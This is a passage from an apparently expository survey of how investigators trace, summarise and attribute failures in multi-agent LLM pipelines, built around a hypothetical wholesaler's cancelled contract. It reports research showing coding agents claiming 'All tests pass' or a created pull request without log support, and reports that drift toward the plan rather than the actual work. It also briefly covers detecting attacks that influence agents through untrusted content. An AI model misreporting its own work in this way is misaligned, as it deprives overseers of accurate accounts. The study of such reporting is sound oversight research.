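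BEEP can follow a request through a queue because ordinary programs keep different requests in different places in memory. A model calculates each output from the whole context, so it has no such separation. Sardianos and colleagues call the problem more severe for agents than the one that led to BEEP, because any token in a shared context might be a cause of any later action.

Giving each agent its own context keeps the provenance graph smaller. The wholesaler's planning agent receives only the flags and its instructions, so the spreadsheet can affect it only through the flags. A pipeline that passes the full message history to every agent loses this benefit.

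Shared memory can link a decision to many earlier runs. Suppose each run reads five memory entries, each written by a different earlier run. A decision could then depend on 5 runs one step back, 25 two steps back and 125 three steps back. A thorough investigator would have to consider everything in those 155 runs.

### Grouping and pruning the context

HANSARD is a proposed design for investigating harm done by groups of agents. To limit the graph's growth, it treats all the text that one source inserts at one time as a single unit. Software outside the agents labels each unit as it enters the context, so nobody has to rely on the agent's account of where the text came from. For the planning agent, the units might be the standing instructions, the first flag and the second flag.

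The software would then narrow down the possible links in three stages:

1. It compares the words and meaning of each unit with those of the agent's output.
2. If it has access to the model's internals, it scores how much each unit seems to have contributed.
3. It removes a remaining unit and reruns the step, which is called ablation.

Sardianos and colleagues accept only ablation as evidence that a unit made a difference. The cheaper stages decide which units are worth testing.

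Comparing texts could easily discard the wrong unit. An instruction to reduce the number of suppliers shares few words with a recommendation to end a contract, but it may have changed the decision. Large units are also a problem, because if a page of standing instructions counts as one unit, the graph can't separate the line about reducing suppliers from the rule about flags. Smaller units would separate them but create more links to test.

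Nobody has yet measured how often this design keeps the right links. Sardianos and colleagues describe it as an architecture, not a system, and leave open whether companies could afford to run it.

### Recovering links from existing logs

Many companies have logs without such labels. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of the same name that tries to rebuild the links afterwards. It first looks for exact matches, such as a filename or storage ID that appears in one tool's result and in a later tool call. It then lists weaker candidates, such as shared values or search terms. Finally, a language model proposes changes to the graph, and the software rejects any that refer to missing items or put an effect before its cause. The graph keeps the three kinds of link distinct, so a reader can check where each one came from.

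On a physics task, AgentTrails showed that several separate results fed into one calculation, whose answer fed into two later ones. The log had recorded only the order of the steps. In the wholesaler's case, matching the exact name of the memory entry could link the memo to the risk agents. The 9% figure would be harder to link to the spreadsheet. The monitoring agent calculated it, so it may not appear in the delivery rows.

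As a first step towards a test, Wu and colleagues marked 234 correct links by hand in ten traces. They call the early results promising but give no accuracy figures.

GRADE, Zhao's scheme, likewise labels each link by the evidence for it. A link is observed if the read or write appears in the trace, declared if extra logging captured it, and inferred if it rests on a stated assumption, such as that each step used all the earlier ones. (Wang and colleagues use "declared" for links that the agent itself reports.) In the six collections of agent runs that Zhao studied, the number of observed links was typically between 0.1% and 1.8% of the number produced by assuming that each step used all the earlier ones.

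A graph that small would be far easier to use, provided it contains the right links. No collection of agent runs has correct labels on a large scale, so Zhao tested the links indirectly by checking whether they helped a simple statistical model predict which runs failed. The links improved on predictions from basic counts, such as the number of steps and tool calls, in three of the six collections, though the gains depended on the statistical model and on which tasks were sampled.

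Zhao then made altered graphs, in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps, but on different ones. If it mattered which steps the links pointed to, the altered graphs should have predicted failure less well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real graphs scored 0.665 and the altered ones 0.654 in the most favourable collection. The average difference across all six collections was close to zero, and none showed a reliable difference.

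The test shows that a tool can predict failures well with a graph whose links point to the wrong steps, so a company that buys a tracing product should ask for a test of the links themselves. The test doesn't show that the observed links are wrong, because the statistical model used only four summary measures of each graph, and two of them could not change when the links moved. Zhao also hasn't tested graphs that mix the three grades, which most companies would have.

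### Following a source through memory

None of this helps if the trail ends at a memory entry. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a tool that checks whether content from untrusted sources influenced what an agent did. It stores a label for the original source with each memory entry and restores the label when a later run retrieves the entry. Like a span link, the label would lead from the 9% memo back to the spreadsheet.

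The label shows only a possible influence, so NeuroTaint checks further when the agent takes a sensitive action, such as sending an email. It looks for signs of the source in the action, from exact copies to text with a similar meaning. If it finds none, it uses a language model to predict, without rerunning the agent, whether the agent would have done the same if the source had contained something neutral.

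Cai and colleagues built 400 test scenarios and designed half of them so that a source would influence an action. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, a tool that relies largely on whether a path connects the source to the action.

| Tool | Influences found, of 200 | Influences missed | False alarms, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 13 | 16 |
| FIDES | 108 | 92 | 106 |

The results for FIDES show that a path by itself proves little. NeuroTaint did much better, but it found only seven of the ten influences in scenarios built on Mem0, a widely used memory system. Most of its misses involved text that agents had reworded several times or retrieved from memory later. Most of its false alarms occurred when the output was on the same topic as the source, or when the model could have known the answer from its training.

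The labels in this test reflect what each scenario was meant to do. When Cai and colleagues replaced the small model that ran the agents with Claude Opus 4.6, the share of influences found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They suggest that stronger models stop some attacks before the sensitive action, but the test still counts those scenarios as misses. The figures therefore only roughly measure how well the tool recognizes real influence.

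### Missed and spurious links

Pruning always risks removing a real link or keeping a spurious one. NeuroTaint produced more false alarms when Cai and colleagues lowered its similarity threshold and more misses when they raised it.

A tool that does well in a balanced test can be useless on a large graph. NeuroTaint raised false alarms in 8% of the scenarios without an influence. If a tool with the same detection and false-alarm rates checked the mail server's million possible links, it would keep 935 of the 1,000 real links and about 80,000 of the 999,000 false ones. Only about 1% of the links it kept would be real. To raise that to half, the tool would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

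Which error is worse depends on why someone is searching. If the wholesaler wants to find every decision that may have relied on the 9% memo, a spurious link wastes a few minutes, while a missed one could leave another good supplier without a contract. If it wants compensation from the company that compiled the spreadsheet, a spurious link could put the blame on the wrong firm.

No single pruned graph suits both purposes, so it is safer to keep the full log and prune only what the investigator sees. King and Chen expected people to use BackTracker this way, starting with a short period and strict filters, then loosening both if the explanation didn't appear. Saving space is a weak reason to delete events, because in Inam and colleagues' tests ordinary lossless compression made the logs 22.8 times smaller, while filtering made them at most 10.8 times smaller.

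## What a human reader can learn from a long trace

Hiding irrelevant links makes a provenance graph smaller, but a person still has to read and interpret the rest. That person is often someone other than a forensic investigator, such as a developer glancing at what a coding agent did or a manager who has to approve a cancellation quickly.

### How large a graph people want

Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Are we there yet?*, asked ten managers of security teams about tools that attach a provenance graph to each alarm. One manager wanted graphs of 10 nodes, three wanted 100, and the rest gave no figure. In a follow-up questionnaire with 37 usable responses, the most common preference was for fewer than 50 nodes.

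Dong and colleagues then tested three tools. One returned the entire graph with each alarm, which on one dataset meant 1,454,033 nodes. Another kept its graphs to 5 to 15 nodes, so an analyst would have little to read about each alarm, but it raised 23 to 90 alarms per computer per day, when the engineers wanted fewer than one every ten days.

These figures measure what security staff would like rather than what they understand. The number of nodes is also a poor guide to how hard an agent's trace is to read. The wholesaler's trace has 22 spans, well within the managers' range, but a single span can contain thousands of words of context.

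### People checking an agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can find an agent's mistakes from its trace. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web for its user and displays its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots.

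In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant, who had ordered a pizza, believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in the basket, although the basket contained two.

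In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of one of three summaries. The full trace was also available.

| Summary | Content | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps, in order | 39% |
| Citation | A short written account, linked to screenshots | 52% |
| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% |

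Participants saw each summary with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Their comments are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because the sequence of steps can look sensible even when one of them contains an error.

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace, so clicking on a requirement opened the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

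| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface didn't help participants catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from participants accepting correct answers they might otherwise have rejected. Participants who missed an error were more confident that they were right. All of these results are uncertain because the study had so few participants. The data are compatible with anything from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just distinguishable from no change.

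The checklist may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick if the agent claimed in the trace to have met it, even when it hadn't. Software that builds such checklists from an agent's own statements would have the same problem.

Participants in the third study could also search the web and redo the task themselves, and several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee agents. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) summarizes theAI oversight study as finding that the developers relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, and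 they mostly gave agents small tasks. Full reviews are presumably even rarer for long tasks.

### What coding agents put in their reports

A developer who spot-checks an agent's work will usually start with the agent's final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of the work these self-reports cover. They analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects and the agents made a total of 355,942 tool calls.

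The researchers compared up to three records of each session: the plan the agent stated, the log of its tool calls, and its self-report. A language model split the plans and reports into separate statements. The researchers then sorted planned, logged and reported actions into the same six types, such as reading, writing and running commands.

Their first measure is omission, the share of actions in the log that no claim in the report refers to:

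omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven, leaving out 90.6% of them. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims.

Their second measure, recoverability, concerns how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. The "reader" was a language model, which listed the types of action that the report implied. The researchers compared its list with the log by counting how many actions of each type the two had in common:

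recoverability = 2 × actions in common ÷ (actions listed + actions in the log)

The average score was 0.202, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as about a fifth of the log. That description is generous, because the score can be higher than the share of the log the model recovered. If the log contains 59 actions and the model lists only four, all of them correct, it has recovered 7% of the log but scores 8/63, or 0.13. The score also ignores details such as which file the agent edited. A human reader who knew the project might recover more, but no people took part in the study.

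Omission from reports was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Nearly all reports are incomplete, so a developer can't treat an incomplete report as a warning sign that the work turned out badly.

### Should a summary leave most things out?

One could object that a good summary should omit most actions, since few readers would want to read 59 of them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich agree that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log.

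Their method also makes high omission almost unavoidable. Each claim can match only one action, so a report with four claims can cover at most 4 of 59 actions, an omission of at least 0.93. If an agent wrote "I updated all twelve test files", the claim would count as covering only one edit. The average omission of 0.906 therefore mostly reflects how short the reports are.

A report's coverage of the actions its reader needs to know about matters more than its coverage of all actions. The omission score gives a search that found nothing the same weight as the deletion of a folder. In these sessions, 1,148 tool calls matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. The share of those calls that the reports mention would be a better test than the share of all actions.

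An agent's report can also include actions or results that are missing from its log. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log shows only searches through the test files and no command that ran them. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge new code into a project), but its log contains no command to create one. About a third of the claims were about outcomes like "all tests pass", which are often what the developer most wants to know.

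The study can't show how common unsupported claims are, because the step meant to measure them failed its validation. Simple rules matched some claims to the log, and a language model judged the rest. When the researchers checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56%. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model judged that the log supported 67% of the claims, while the researchers found support for 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall figure of 35.3% of claims lacking support. The hand-checked figure isn't a good estimate for all reports either, because the sample left out the claims that the rules could match.

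The omission score depends partly on the same model's matches. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that a lenient model can only make the score too low, by making reports look more complete than they are. Since a claim can match only one action, better matching would not change the average much.

### Reports that resemble the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether an agent that departs from its plan goes on to write a report that fits the plan better than the work. They define two more measures:

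divergence = 1 − (planned actions that also occur, in order, in the log ÷ all planned actions)

repair index = share of the report's actions that occur, in order, in the plan − share that occur, in order, in the log

Other actions can come between the planned steps, as long as the steps happen in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and stops without running the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests.

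| Record | Actions |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, read, write |
| Report | write, execute |

Two of the three planned actions are in the log, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Both of the report's actions are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the repair index is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan, and a negative one means it is closer to the log.

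Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was zero and 38.7% of sessions had a positive index, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents diverged further from their plans (correlation 0.55). The median was negative where agents followed their plans exactly and positive where they departed furthest. Controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report hardly changed the relationship.

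Some of the association between divergence and the repair index may be built into the measures, because both use the log. If an agent only reads files, its log will match most plans and most reports poorly, which raises both measures. Controlling for length doesn't remove this effect. The language model that picked out the plans passed its validation, scoring 0.814 against a required 0.75.

Even if the drift is real, it doesn't show that the agents meant to mislead anyone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that training may favour coherent stories, or that models may use the plan as a template when they summarize. The practical lesson for a reader is to check the log for any step that appears in both the plan and the report.

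All of this evidence comes from coding agents, and 83% of the sessions used one product, Claude Code. The figures shouldn't be applied to the wholesaler's pipeline, where the monitoring agent made two tool calls and a one-sentence report could easily mention both.

### Summaries that link back to the record

A summary can be short without asking its reader to take it on trust, if each claim leads to the evidence for it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a tool that does this for coding agents. It works in three stages:

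1. Ordinary code saves the agent's messages, tool calls and results.
2. A language model groups these records into units of work, such as a command and its output, and groups the units into phases, such as inspection or testing.
3. The model adds links between them, including `uses`, `produces`, `checked_by` and `supports`.

A reader who doubts a conclusion can follow its `supports` links to a table or an edited file, then open the original records. In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. After the function passed its tests, the agent looked at how the library handles missing nodes, corrected the function and ran another test. The agent's final message mentioned one successful test run, but the graph shows readers which test covered which behaviour.

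The saved records are reliable, but the groups and links are a model's interpretation, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They keep the records visible so that readers can check the graph. The case studies show that readers can trace a claim back to the records, but not that they would do so, or that they would catch more errors if they did.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) adds a report between the trace and the summary. The software splits the user's request into requirements. At each step it records whether the agent acts as though it has settled a requirement, and whether the trace contains evidence that settles it. A language model proposes these entries with pointers to the trace, and ordinary code rejects any whose pointers don't lead to suitable evidence. If the agent moves on without evidence, the report labels the requirement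 "ungrounded". If a tool has returned the answer but the agent carries on as though it hadn't, the label is "missed external evidence". A language model then turns the report into a short narrative.

Vineis and colleagues ran this method on 548 traces of agents answering questions. For 32 of the traces, they compared the method's reports with ones a person had built from the original record. The method reproduced 82% of the person's entries on average, against 6% when the same model filled in the whole report at once. An entry counted as wrong if any detail was wrong, and the model was small, so the gap may be narrower with stronger models. Human raters gave a favourable overall rating to 97% of the method's narratives, compared with 31% of those the model wrote directly from the trace.

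These ratings are good evidence that the narratives are better explanations, but they don't show whether the narratives help people notice mistakes. Participants in the aquarium researchers' final study also liked the new interface but caught no more errors with it.

Another approach is to select the few decisions that a person ought to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this partly on real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. Eight language models were each given the record up to that point and had to identify the decision. Arranging the record into a graph of requests, actions and responses helped most of them, but none scored above 0.52 out of 1 for describing the decision. A manager who saw only the decisions selected by such a tool would miss many that mattered.

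### The manager's paragraph

Suppose the wholesaler's manager read this: "We recommend cancelling. The supplier delivers 9% of its orders late, above our limit of 5%, and two risk checks flagged it." This is a fair summary of the run, except that the 9% figure is false. It leaves out most of what the agents did, but adding every tool call would not have revealed the error, because the same figure appears throughout the trace. Each step also follows from the one before, so the process looks reasonable.

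The method of Vineis and colleagues might make the paragraph more convincing, because a tool returned the rows behind the 9% and the report would show the late-delivery rate as supported by external evidence. Links like LEDGER's would be more useful, because the manager could follow them from the recommendation to the spreadsheet and might notice that its latest delivery was weeks old. The figure would also lack a `checked_by` link, but a manager in a hurry is unlikely to notice that.

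It would be better to state the gap: "The 9% comes from a spreadsheet last updated on 3 August. No agent compared it with current delivery records." With these two extra sentences, the manager can see exactly what to check. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies valued lists of assumptions for this reason, and some used them to find errors. But participants using the final interface, which included such a list, still missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers, so a warning may not be enough.

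For a decision as serious as ending a contract, the wholesaler could require the manager to look up the late-delivery rate in the current records and enter it before approving. The manager probably had time to do this in the 25 minutes before the approval. They would have found a rate of 3%, and the trace would contain evidence of the check as well as the time of the click.

The software should also save the paragraph exactly as the manager saw it. Otherwise, someone who later reads the full trace may assume the manager knew about the spreadsheet or the instruction to reduce the number of suppliers, when the paragraph mentioned neither.

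## Finding the faulty step by reading the trace

People miss many of an agent's errors even when they have a well-designed trace, so developers also ask a language model to find the fault in failed runs. Identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run is called failure attribution. Researchers test a method by comparing its answers with labels on a collection of failed runs. The labels depend on what "responsible" means, and two of the main benchmarks define it differently.

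### Two definitions of the decisive step

Much of the research uses the definition of a decisive error from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states it formally. A step in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded had the agent taken a correct action that was possible at that step, with everything before it unchanged and the run continuing from there. A run may contain several decisive errors, and the method has to find the earliest.

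*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the TraceElephant benchmark, in which the target is the earliest step after which every possible continuation of the run would fail. This is the last step at which a different action would have saved the run, whereas Who&When uses roughly the first.

In the cancelled-contract case, the failure is the loss of a supplier that was within the 5% limit.

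| Definition | Decisive step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | The monitoring agent's memo | A memo with the 3% figure would have led to no flags, and presumably to no cancellation. |
| TraceElephant | The cancellation itself | The manager could have refused, and even after the approval the execution agent could have held back. |

The Who&When answer is more useful for repairing the data, and the TraceElephant answer for locating the last safeguard. But under TraceElephant's formal definition, an execution agent that did exactly as it was told would be at fault. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this by adding a rule about roles. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent responsible for checking facts misses the error, the decisive step is the failed check. By that rule, the decisive step here is the manager's approval. A tool like Jin and colleagues' could not identify that step,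 because it examines only the actions of models.

### How researchers label failed runs

Who&When contains 184 failed runs on general tasks, such as finding and combining information from the web. In 126 of them, software had assembled a team of agents for the task, and these runs average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and average 51.6 steps. Experts read each run and agreed on which agent and step were responsible for the failure. In early tests, GPT-4o named the right agent in just over half the runs after a single reading, but the right step in only about 13%, close to random guessing.

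Part of the difficulty is that Who&When's traces contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of Who&When's runs, developers can't reliably identify the fault from the outputs alone. TraceElephant has 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and its traces also include the full input to each model call, the tool results and a description of the system. The table shows how GPT-4o did when Chen and colleagues hid some of this information but let the model look up individual steps.

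| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

Runs in two of the three systems average about 20 and 29 model calls, so a random guess at the faulty step would be right roughly 3% to 5% of the time. Inputs help because outputs alone show only the order of events. If the wholesaler's trace contained the planning agent's recommendation but not its context, a reader couldn't tell whether the agent had received two flags or none. Tracing tools often omit both inputs and outputs by default.

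Errors near the start of a run can be especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, GPT-4o identified the faulty step 52% of the time when the error was in the last third of the run, but only 8% of the time when it was in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad early decision may have no visible effect until much later. The wholesaler's memo is an error of this kind.

In two of TraceElephant's three systems, the labelled steps are mostly early ones, much as they are in Who&When. This also raises doubt about whether the labels follow the formal definition, because a capable agent can often recover from an early mistake, so failure should usually become inevitable late in a run. The experts may have labelled the origin of the error instead.

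In *Who&When Pro* (2026), Jin and colleagues take a successful run, replay it exactly up to some step, insert an error there and let the agents continue. They keep the result only if the run now fails. Because they chose where to put the error, they can label the faulty step without anyone having to read the trace and judge where it went wrong. They built 12,326 failed runs this way from 26 existing benchmarks, covering text, images and video.

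The method has two weaknesses. Agents' own mistakes may be subtler than inserted ones, so a tool that does well on inserted mistakes could do worse on real failures. Because agents vary from run to run, some runs might also have failed after the replayed part even without the inserted error.

### Showing the model less of the trace

A model that reads a long trace can miss the relevant step among hundreds of others. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter called DuoTrace that removes most steps before the model reads the trace. A neural network trained only on successful runs compresses a description of each step and then tries to reconstruct it. The network reconstructs unfamiliar kinds of steps badly, so a large error marks a step as unusual and raises its score. The score also rises if the step is much more unusual than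 the step that started it.

DuoTrace keeps the 20% of steps with the highest scores, along with the steps that started them and the steps they directly started. A language model then searches the remaining steps for the fault. Zhang and colleagues added this filter to six existing methods and tested them on Who&When. On average, accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points for identifying the faulty agent and 7.7 points for identifying the faulty step. GPT-5 improved the most, from 44.6% to 62.5% for the agent and from 16.3% to 29.9% for the step.

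The labelled step was among the top 20% in 91% of the long runs and 98% of the short ones, so the filter rarely discarded it in this test. The filter might discard the wholesaler's error, which entered through a routine step. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure deviation from normal runs, not responsibility for the failure, and that a fault resembling normal behaviour may not reach the model.

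### Following an error as it spreads

An alternative is to work out how the error travelled. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, do this in five stages, mostly with a language model:

1. Find the step at which the failure became visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. Work out which later steps used information from which earlier ones.
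3. Trace that information back from the failure. Then go forward again through the same steps, marking where an error entered, spread, changed or disappeared.
4. Look separately for loops in which agents keep trying to do the same thing without progress.
5. Choose up to two suspects from stage 3 and two from stage 4, and judge whether a small repair to each would have prevented the failure.

In the wholesaler's trace, this method could show that the 9% figure came from the memo and that the risk agents passed it on. But someone would first have to establish that the figure was false, because otherwise the run looks like a success.

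In stage 5, the model reads the trace and predicts what a repair would have done, without rerunning anything. If several repairs seem likely to work, it follows preset rules about responsibility, such as choosing the step that introduced an error over one that passed it on.

### Accuracy in late 2026

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports some of the newest results, from November. Its method starts at the end of the run and follows handovers and repeated text back to the steps that produced the result. It then gives the model those steps in detail and the rest in outline. The table compares the three methods on Who&When. Zhang and colleagues' figures are for their filter combined with CORRECT, an earlier method that uses patterns from past errors.

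| Method | Model | Right agent, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| One reading of the whole trace | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.5% | 62.1% | 39.7% | 3.4% |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.4% | 65.5% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 66.7% | 74.1% | 50.0% | 32.8% |
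| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-plus | 72.2% | 72.4% | 58.7% | 31.0% |

All three methods usually name the right agent. On long runs they name the right step about a third of the time, which is far better than chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the newest model in the table, did no better than chance at finding the step in long runs when it read the whole trace in one pass. How the trace is organized evidently matters a great deal, though the strongest models of late 2026 might depend on this less.

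The table doesn't show which method is best, because the models differ and Luo and colleagues gave theirs the correct answer to each task, while Liao and colleagues did not. The differences are also small in absolute terms. Liao and colleagues report an improvement of 3.45 percentage points over the previous best on the long runs, which is two more correct answers out of 58.

The faulty step is even harder to find in longer traces. Luo and colleagues also tested their method on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the method found the exact step in 23.6% of runs and came within five steps in 36.2%. When the same model read the whole trace once, it found the exact step in 1.1% of runs. Picking one of 156 steps at random would be right about 0.6% of the time.

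Training a model for the task can matter more than its size. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on its own successful attempts while improving the software around it. The trained model beat the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14.2 percentage points at naming the agent at fault on TraceElephant, and Qwen3.8-Max by 4.4 points on *Who&When Pro*. Su and colleagues call attribution in that benchmark's single-agent runs nearly saturated, so scores there have little room to rise.

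### When the experts disagree

Experts can disagree about which agent and step were at fault, so a score below 100% is not always the method's fault. Three annotators labelled TraceElephant's runs independently, then discussed the uncertain ones. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The final labels are unanimous, but an expert working alone would not have matched all of them.

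Experts agree much more on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) asked annotators to sort failures on a coding benchmark into types, including failures by the agent and defects in the task. Agreement was 0.929 on a similar scale. GPT-5.2 Codex, which could run the code and the tests, reached 0.833. A company might therefore be able to reliably tell whether the agents or their data were at fault, even if nobody could agree on the exact step.

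Some disagreement arises because a run can contain many errors. The 148 traces in TRAIL, a collection described in *CatchBench* (2026), contain 841 errors, an average of nearly six per trace. A benchmark that accepts only one step as the answer counts the others as wrong, even if some of them contributed to the failure.

The Who&When definition also has a problem when two errors are each enough to cause a failure. Suppose the memo had correctly said 3%, but both risk agents misread it as 8% and raised a flag. The planning agent needs only one flag, so correcting either risk agent alone would not have saved the contract, and neither flag is a decisive error. The earliest step where a different action would have saved the contract is the planning agent's recommendation, even though that agent followed its rule. If a decisive step must also be a mistake, this failure has no decisive step. The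 degree of responsibility used in database research handles this case better, because it would give each flag a score of 1/2.

Other benchmarks allow more than one answer. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed to a failure. It started with 100 failed runs and removed 12 because the agents' behaviour had not caused the failure. A method that must name an agent can't allow for that possibility. In MP-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues also used, a run can have several defensible causes, and methods rank the steps instead of choosing one. On MP-Bench's hand-designed runs, adding DuoTrace to CORRECT raised the score for its five top-ranked steps from 0.42 to 0.47, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

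### What agreement with the labels means

A method that matched every label in Who&When would agree with the experts about which correction would have made each run succeed, but the experts judged this by reading the traces and didn't test the corrections. Luo and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they haven't tested whether correcting the steps their method identifies would make the runs succeed. A perfect score on *Who&When Pro* would be stronger evidence that a method finds the steps that caused the failures, because the original runs succeeded without the inserted errors.

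Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label based on a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. In one benchmark of attacks on agents, for example, 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify reached the agent through a reply from an outside service. But the benchmark's designers had put 84.6% of the classified tasks in that category, so the figure doesn't show that agents are too trusting of such replies.

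Reading the transcript is still a sensible way to decide where to look first. A developer with a 156-step trace can check a few suspected steps much faster than all of them, and can test the most likely by replay.

This method is much less suited to the owner's question when the decision was sound. Under Jin and colleagues' definition, a successful run has no root cause. But their tool scores every step and returns the highest, so given a justified cancellation, it would still return a step as the faulty one. The owner might want to know about the 5% rule, the accurate late-delivery rate and the instruction to reduce the number of suppliers. Training a method only to find errors does not teach it to report these, because none of them is an error.

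## Showing by replay that a step made the difference

Experts who label a failed run by reading its transcript are predicting how the run would have gone if some step had been different. A replay can test that prediction by rerunning the pipeline with the step changed, and it works for sound decisions as well as mistakes. To interpret the result, the owner needs a definition of cause, and the most familiar definition is hard to apply to the two risk agents.

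### The but-for test

The owner is asking for a causal claim about a particular event, such as "this spreadsheet caused this cancellation", rather than a general one, such as "stale spreadsheets lead to wrong cancellations". *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) traces most of the recent definitions of this kind of causation to the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 work. The idea is that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Lawyers call this the but-for test.

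Suppose the planning agent recommends cancelling the contract if and only if it receives at least one flag, and the manager and the execution agent follow its recommendation. The memo passes the but-for test, because without it neither risk agent would have raised a flag. The manager's approval also passes. Neither flag passes on its own, because the other would still be enough to end the contract, but removing both would have saved it. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

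### Halpern's definition

Halpern, a computer scientist, revised a definition developed earlier with Judea Pearl. It allows us to hold some facts fixed while we imagine a change. An event X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. If X had been different, while certain other facts stayed exactly as they were in the actual run, the outcome would not have happened.
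3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The second condition does most of the work. In symbols, it requires that

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

where x′ is some other value of X, W is the set of facts held at their actual values w, and ¬φ means that the outcome φ doesn't occur. W can be empty, so anything that passes the but-for test is also a cause under this definition.

Each flag alone still fails the test, because holding the other flag at its actual value guarantees the cancellation. The two flags together pass, so the pair is a cause and each flag is part of a cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant additions, such as an unrelated email added to the two flags. If the planning agent had needed two flags to cancel the contract, removing either would have prevented the cancellation, and each flag would have been a cause by itself.

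The verdict depends on which facts we use to describe the case. Suppose we add three yes-or-no facts: whether the recommendation rested on the first flag only, on the second only, or on both. In the actual run it rested on both. If we hold "first only" and "second only" at "no" and remove the first flag, no route to a recommendation remains. The first flag is therefore a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning so is the second. Halpern defends this result for a similar example about a forest fire, arguing that anyone who adds such facts must care how the outcome came about. The owner therefore has to decide whether "cancelled on one flag" and "cancelled on two" count as the same outcome. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of actual cause is the right one, and tries only to show that this one is useful.

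### A backup agent that stayed idle

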